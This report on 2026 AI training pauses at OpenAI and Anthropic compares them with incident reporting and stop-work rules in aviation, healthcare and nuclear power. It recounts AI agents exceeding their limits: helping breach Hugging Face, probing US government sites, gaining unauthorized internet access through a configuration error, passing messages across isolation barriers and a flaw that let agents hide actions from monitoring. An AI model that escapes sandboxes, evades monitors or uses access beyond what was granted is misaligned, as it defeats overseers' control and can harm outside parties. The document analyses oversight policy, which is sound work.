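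| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Hugging Face breach and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks | OpenAI | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | In outline by July 30, in detail on August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | As above | One reinforcement learning run | As above | Unknown, still on hold on August 18 | OpenAI | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | August 18 |
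| OpenAI's Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Astra work below a stricter security standard | Astra work that met the standard | From about August 7, partly in force on August 18 | OpenAI | Meeting the standard | August 7 |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer | Two incidents that came to light in late July | Some training | Not stated | Several weeks | Anthropic | Not stated | About September 1 |
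| OpenAI's most advanced models, September | A model's unauthorized internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use | Not stated | Up to 11 days, ending October 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | September 25; restart on October 23 |
| Anthropic's next model, November | No incident | Pretraining | Other research, existing products | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | A higher standard of security and alignment | November 30 |

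### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI described the terms of its main pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then decided job by job what else could resume.

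OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them against attacks and extend monitoring. OpenAI didn't give the dates, but the pause had probably begun by July 30, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause its own training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

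The hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run lasted longer. On August 18 the company was still waiting for more evidence from smaller runs and tests that its models behaved as intended. It isn't publicly known whether the run has started, or when. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training of the most advanced models resumed on October 1 after a second pause, but didn't specify whether that included the held run. If the second pause covered it, the run started either within about a month after August 18 or no earlier than October 1. If the hold began in late July, it lasted at least three weeks and possibly more than two months.

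On August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development in that case, so it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Of the voluntary pauses, this one came closest to a pre-commitment, because OpenAI had written the rule before it had the test results.

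An earlier pause got less attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model trained for long tasks from limited internal use after staff saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. It published this account on July 20, a day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Forlini called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, which is true only if withdrawing a model from internal use doesn't count as pausing development.

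### Whether the breach caused the changes

Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters at an August 18 briefing that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that the company presented the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable.

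There is probably some truth in this, since a model with Astra's suspected abilities would have needed stronger isolation even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. But in a post that day, OpenAI listed the incident first among the developments that had made its work more urgent, and said its first restrictions came "immediately following" it. Altman had also said that the breach forced the pause. The remark was about the safeguards, so it doesn't directly contradict Altman, but it makes OpenAI's future conduct harder to predict. If rising capabilities were the main reason for the changes, outsiders can't assume that another similar breach would lead to another pause.

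### The September pause

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press story (Condon, 2026), connected the two announcements. In one incident, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents apparently obtained nothing that wasn't public.

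OpenAI later gave a different cause. According to Reuters, the company said it had paused training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Later accounts date that incident to September 20. The pause lasted 11 days if training stopped that day, or six if it stopped on the day of the announcement. The later explanation is more specific, and the Associated Press may have relied on the timing of the two announcements.

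The September pause was wider than the August one in at least one respect. OpenAI had evidently stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that it resumed both. The company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision entirely to OpenAI.

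OpenAI did more before this restart than it is known to have done in July, when hacking tests resumed two days after staff found the compromised package service. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. The pause also had some benefit for people outside OpenAI, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

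On August 18, after the two-week August pause had ended, OpenAI described new controls meant to ensure that a single compromise couldn't by itself give a model unauthorized internet access. In the incident about a month later, one configuration error was enough to give a model that access. OpenAI had only started to introduce the controls, so the incident suggests that training had resumed before the protection was complete, though it doesn't prove that the controls were badly designed.

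Still, OpenAI had become quicker to stop. In June, its responders saw agents communicating across a barrier and advised that the test could continue. In September, it stopped training its most capable models because of limited internet access, even though there was no reported damage to another company.

### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic disclosed its summer pause around the beginning of September. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic said the model initially believed it was in a simulation and still believed so after finding evidence that it was on the live internet.

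In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It hasn't given clear enough dates to show whether it changed its mind soon afterwards or was already holding back some training at the time. Either way, customers and officials who relied on the August statement would have misunderstood how Anthropic was responding.

Anthropic used part of the summer to build a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but those moves began in April, before the incidents, so the pause didn't cause them.

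Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a lab holding back without a breach. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining the model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety-related projects, and that its current models remained available.

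Amodei doesn't regard the delay as a pause in AI development. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued for going slowly enough to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 42-day November delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the model behind the figure slightly underestimated the effect.

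The gap is probably so large because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The group estimated that following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This shorter wait would have a greater effect because it would apply to each new model and slow the research itself.

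All of these figures are medians from wide ranges. The AI Futures Project also has a position in the debate, since it wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. It estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, while Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed those capabilities by only a weekend.

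### The halt the government ordered

In June the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models. US officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services might exploit the software flaws such models can find, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The government eased the restrictions around the start of July, so the full suspension lasted five weeks at most.

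The White House order took models away from people who were using them. None of the companies' own pauses is known to have taken a public product offline, which a company would normally try hardest to avoid. The White House did not stand to lose sales as Anthropic did, and it acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for a breach.

OpenAI agreed to a government request to postpone its GPT-5.6 models that same month. It objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users and businesses and should not become the long-term default. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9. On July 7, OpenAI resumed the internal tests in which one of those models would help break into Hugging Face. The government had delayed the public release over hacking risks, but its review evidently did not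 change the internal testing that led to the breach.

A government's willingness to intervene can also change quickly. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in late September that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". A company could not have used the June order to predict what would lead to the next one.

### Did the pauses cost much?

There is good evidence that the labs gave something up. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Forlini reported that experts consulted by Fortune put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach at $4 million to $15 million. These estimates cover safeguards and the investigation, but neither company has put a figure on the lost training time.

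Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week stop would erase about half of a three-month lead if the rival kept working. But OpenAI had also lost perhaps three and a half weeks of some training to its own pauses since July, and a pause changes a company's relative position less when its competitors slow down at about the same time.

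The pauses may also have benefited the companies. Nolan noted that both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. A short, well-publicized pause could help with investors, regulators and recruits. The pauses could still be sincere, but the possible benefits make a voluntary pause weaker evidence of what a lab would do if stopping brought no credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* described commercial pressure as the real test of the Astra slowdown.

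It is fair to criticize the pauses for being short and for letting the companies decide when to restart. That they were partial is not necessarily a fault, since even Los Alamos kept some work running during its widest halt. It matters more whether a company stopped the dangerous work. OpenAI did so in July, when it stopped models from running code and using tools that could reach the internet. Anthropic's November delay is harder to judge, because its existing models remain in use while it improves the protection of their successor.

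Not every pause followed harm. OpenAI's summer training pause is the clearest example of one that did, and Anthropic's partly fits. The November delay didn't follow harm, and the Astra slowdown followed test results, although OpenAI announced it less than three weeks after disclosing its part in the breach. Nolan reported that a commentator known as Roon, whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but wrote that next time the labs should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

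### What outsiders could check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step. But he told Fortune that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

The Astra slowdown was the most predictable of the pauses because a published rule required it. Rivals and regulators could not have looked up in advance what would trigger the others or how long they would last. The pauses were even harder to verify than to predict. OpenAI did not disclose its October 1 restart until 22 days later, and until then anyone relying on its September announcement would have thought training was still on hold. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research said that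 an earlier pilot review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Reuters reported, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Readers of Amodei's November announcement had the same difficulty, because they could not see what Anthropic's chips were doing. Under StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. A third pointed to the staff Anthropic had moved to safety work as a sign that the company was making a real sacrifice.

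Anthropic may be better able to answer such doubts now than it was in the summer. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. If they can see training schedules and are free to publish what they find, they could confirm that Anthropic stopped a run, didn't just move the computers to an equivalent one, and finished the promised security work before resuming.

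## Do incident reports reach someone who can stop the work?

A company can stop dangerous work only if the people who notice a problem tell someone with the power to stop it. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 compromise didn't know what responders to the June 27 alert had found, which is an example of structural secrecy. The aviation industry has been trying for fifty years to get reports of problems to people who can act on them.

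### How aviation collects bad news

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely descend. All 92 people aboard died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

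Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA. Their names and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. Analysts read the report, sometimes phone the reporter with questions, and then return the strip, so NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. The reporter keeps the stamped strip as proof of filing.

In return, the FAA promises not to use the report against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license. To qualify, the person must have broken the rule unintentionally, filed within ten days, and had no other violation in the past five years. The promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

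NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but when a report describes a continuing one, such as a misleading runway sign, it alerts whoever can deal with it, usually the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes many reports, without names, in a database that researchers search for patterns. NASA says it has received more than two million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

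This process is too slow to stop a particular flight, but the captain can already do that. The FAA's promise doesn't bind employers, so many American airlines run a second program, in which representatives of the company, the FAA and usually the union review each report together and agree on what to do.

### Sparing mistakes and punishing recklessness

The principle behind these protections is called *just culture*. The EU's 2014 regulation on aviation reporting defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

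The psychologist James Reason suggested a test for telling the two apart in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An investigator asks whether other people with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one of them won't prevent a repeat, and it will teach the rest to keep quiet. In the case of the OpenAI responders who advised that the June test could go on, an investigator would ask what other responders would have advised given the same alert.

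Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that no fixed line separates honest error from recklessness, so what matters is who draws it. A manager who draws it after a disaster is likely to judge the decision by its result. This is a good reason to decide who will judge, and by what test, before anything goes wrong.

Legal protection can lead people to report more. Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their own errors until a 2001 law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Reports then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). The law changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from removing the fear of punishment.

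### How much goes unreported

Measuring under-reporting requires finding incidents without relying on reports. The inspector general of the US health department did this for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors had reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, looking for harm caused by their care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals what had happened to 293 of the cases the doctors found.

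| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found harm in the records | 293 | – |
| Staff reported it | 40 | 14% |
| The hospital investigated | 28 | 70% |
| The hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 18% |

Fewer than 2 percent of the cases led to a change. If staff had reported every case and the hospitals had handled the extra reports the same way, that share would have risen only to 70 percent of 18 percent, or about one in eight. Better reporting would have left most of the problem in place, because the hospitals rarely acted on the reports they had.

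Not every case called for a new policy, since the doctors judged fewer than half of the injuries preventable. The figures are also old, but a 2025 follow-up by the inspector general, on patients hospitalized in October 2018, found that hospitals still failed to record half of the harm.

No comparable study exists for AI labs. To do one, someone would have to search a lab's logs for cases where models broke their limits, then check how many of those cases staff had reported and what managers did next.

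### Why people don't report

Unclear definitions were the main reason harmful events went unreported in the hospital study. Administrators said that roughly three-fifths of all the harmful events were ones staff did not think they were supposed to report. Another quarter were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer of 2026, when its incident categories did not always fit what its agents were doing.

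People also stop reporting when their reports seem to have no effect. Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). Lack of feedback was the barrier respondents named most often, cited by 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses. Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report.

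Fear is harder to measure, because frightened people may not admit to it. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, compared eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). Units whose nurses found their managers approachable recorded more medication errors than the others. Edmondson concluded that these nurses were probably more willing to discuss their errors, not more careless. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a low incident count isn't necessarily good news. It also complicates comparisons between AI labs, since the lab that admits to the most incidents may be looking harder for them.

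### Uber hides a breach

In November 2016, two hackers emailed Uber to say they had taken its data. They had records of 57 million passengers and drivers, including the license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The news quickly reached Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, which was investigating Uber's security because of a breach in 2014.

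Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. According to the US Justice Department, he told his team to say outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards researchers for reporting flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Evidence at Sullivan's trial showed that Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew of the breach, but prosecutors did not charge him.

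When Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan removed key details from a summary his team had written. Khosrowshahi still learned the truth. Uber disclosed the breach that November and dismissed Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

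The report of this breach did reach someone with authority, and Uber closed the route the hackers had used. But Sullivan hid the breach from the one outside body that was already examining Uber's security. The secrecy also harmed another company, Lynda.com, which prosecutors said the same hackers went on to break into. Sullivan was convicted for hiding the breach, not for the breach itself, which is roughly the distinction just culture would make.

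### Warnings at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that executives told staff that April and informed the board, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The executives' reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

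Unlike Uber, OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach, and Metz did not report that it misled any regulator. But for more than a year, outsiders who might have questioned its security did not know about the breach. After the breach, an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, but the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

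AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter, reported that staff had taken similar concerns to top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of those who spoke up concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories, and does not keep model weights in the shared repository. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources.

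Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. Executives told them that tests had to move quickly, and the employees said the company added no safeguards. Outside researchers who found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports too.

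After the June alert, knowledge of the agents' message board never reached the leaders who needed it, so a better route for passing on findings might have helped. These emails did reach the executives, who refused, so a new hotline would have delivered the same message to the same people. The gap the emails warned about also turned out to be real, since OpenAI had monitoring software but was not running it on the July tests.

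OpenAI disputes that it ignores such warnings. A spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story. The summary also cites employees who say that president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey make most of the everyday security decisions, with Altman less involved. If they are right, one of the people deciding whether to slow a test for security reasons also shares responsibility for releasing models.

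David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doesn't think better channels or rules would be enough. In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants labs to have layered protections like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. He didn't blame individuals, writing that his former colleagues "work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

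The industries Robinson admires relied on more than goodwill to develop their habits. Danish controllers, for example, began reporting their errors within a year of a change in the law. Still, Robinson is probably right that a rule achieves little if managers resent it.

### Three researchers dismissed

News broke on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

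The three researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

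The fired researchers set out their case in an open letter on October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists these as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter said that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had been normal until then.

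Neither side has published the messages at issue, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. But whoever is right, if other employees don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are still safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining what the rule was and how the researchers broke it, without revealing the secrets.

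### Who should investigate

In late July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents defy their developers or users, and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's May report had already documented 44 such incidents, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

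Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or would have gone further. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the planned fix would address it. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests a shorter first inquiry to make the basic facts public.

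The inquiry that OpenAI allowed in August met only part of this, because it didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. Redwood Research still said OpenAI set "an excellent precedent" by providing staff interviews and records, and few companies have let outsiders see as much. But employees may be less open in the next inquiry if they believe Korbak lost his job over how he talked to METR.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that incident reporting based on public data is inadequate for AI agents. It contrasts this reporting with aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect extensive data on both accidents and near misses.

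METR's questions are mainly about why the model misbehaved. Investigators could answer all of them without finding out who approved the July 7 restart or why executives turned down the request for more monitoring. Aircraft accident investigators routinely examine management decisions as well as mechanical failures, and AI incident investigators would need to do the same to explain why work continued.

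### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require, or soon will require, developers of the most capable models to report incidents. The last column shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied and its deadline had been counted from July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face.

| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Time limit | Due date for the July breach |
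|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | August 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2, 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 5 days in the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 |

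All three dates fall after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. The reporting deadlines are counted from when a company learns of an incident, and OpenAI took a week to learn of this one.

It's also unclear whether the California law covered the breach. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not escape,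 so lawyers could argue either way about whether that exception applies. New York's definition is broadly similar.

The EU's code comes closer, because it mentions cyberattacks and models that copy out their own weights. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The underlying law applies to models on the EU market, so it's disputable whether it covers a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

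The June 27 alert would probably not have qualified under any of these rules, since nobody then knew of harm to anyone outside OpenAI. Aviation's system exists largely to collect events with no known harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a broader trigger. A company would first write down its argument that a model poses no national security threat, and would then have to report any event that weakened the argument within 24 hours. This would catch near misses, but Ortega limits the proposal to models already released to the public, so it would also have missed the June tests.

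California's protections for employees may matter more than its deadlines. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk a way to report concerns anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, which addresses the Australian doctors' and nurses' complaint about feedback. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law bars retaliation against these employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with authority to investigate, but outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list.

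### Whether any of it obliges a halt

None of these reporting duties requires a company to stop work. A lab could file a complete report with California on the fifteenth day and keep its tests running throughout.

California requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to stop and then didn't would be breaking the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The experts Fortune consulted estimated that the computing for just investigating the Hugging Face breach cost at least $4 million. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

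The European Commission has the strongest power. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. But it may choose not to, and withdrawing a model from sale would not necessarily stop training or internal testing, where the July breach began. In the US, bills that would let the government block dangerous models have not become law.

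## Which rules make work stop in other industries?

Unlike the laws on reporting AI incidents, rules in several other industries make people stop work. A nuclear plant's license states how long the reactor may run with broken safety equipment. Oil companies commonly let any worker halt a job, and Toyota lets any worker stop the assembly line. In many clinical trials, an outside committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend ending the trial. Some software companies stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often.

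| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | If nobody acts | Deadline | Restart condition | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limiting condition | Safety equipment is out of service | The license; operators carry it out | The reactor must shut down | Hours or days, depending on the equipment | The equipment works again | License violation, possible fine |
| Stop-work authority on an oil rig | Work looks unsafe to someone | Any worker | Work continues | None | A person in charge finds it safe | Up to the company in 2010 |
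| Toyota line cord | Any defect or delay | Any line worker, then a team leader | After a pull, the line stops | About a minute | The team leader clears the problem | No formal one |
| Trial monitoring committee | Signs of harm, clear benefit or futility | The committee recommends, the sponsor decides | The trial continues | Scheduled reviews | Stopped trials seldom restart | Questions from regulators and ethics boards |
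| Software error budget | Too much failure in a set period | A formula; an executive settles disputes | Releases freeze | When the budget runs out | The service meets its target again | Up to the company |

### A reactor's clock

US nuclear plants run under licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each license contains *limiting conditions for operation*, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. Safety systems have backups so that no single failure can disable them. When a backup breaks, the system may still work, but one more failure could disable it. The NRC then gives operators a set time to restore the backup or put the plant in a safe condition.

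Emergency diesel generators are a good example because they power the cooling equipment if the plant loses grid power. License pages on file with the NRC set out what operators must do if two required generators are out of service. Suppose both fail at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

| Deadline | What operators must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | Checked that both power connections from the grid work, with further checks at least every eight hours |
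| Monday, 10:00 a.m. | Repaired one generator |
| Monday, 4:00 p.m. | If neither works, reached "hot standby", with the nuclear reaction stopped but the plant still hot |
| Tuesday, 10:00 p.m. | Reached "cold shutdown", with the cooling water below its boiling point |

If operators repair one generator at 9:30, the plant gets a longer limit for the other, but that limit still counts from 8:00, when the generator failed. Operators therefore can't gain time by fixing one generator to restart the clock for the other. They also only have to establish that a generator doesn't work, not whether the reactor is in danger.

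The two-hour limit is a compromise because an immediate shutdown has its own risk. The NRC explains that it could destabilize the grid and cut off the plant's outside power just when the plant has no generators. NRC's *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994) allow more time for less urgent failures, such as 72 hours to restore lost connections to the grid.

The limits can also change. A temporary note in one license extended a generator's limit from 7 days to 14 while workers cleaned its fuel storage tank, provided that a smaller tank stayed above its alarm level. The NRC also drafted a model request for plants that wanted 7 days instead of 72 hours to repair part of the system that sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident. The agency can also agree not to enforce a deadline for a short time. But a plant has to make its case and get an answer before the deadline.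 If it keeps running past the deadline without approval, it violates its license and has to report the violation.

### How Davis-Besse won a delay

In 2001, inspectors found cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel in South Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could run safely without an inspection. Plants had to shut down to inspect the tubes. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut the plant down for refueling.

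Davis-Besse's license allowed no leakage through the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water. The antinuclear group NIRS, citing an NRC task force, noted that the plant had to begin shutting down within six hours of determining that it had such a leak. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds. Nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down, so the six-hour deadline never took effect.

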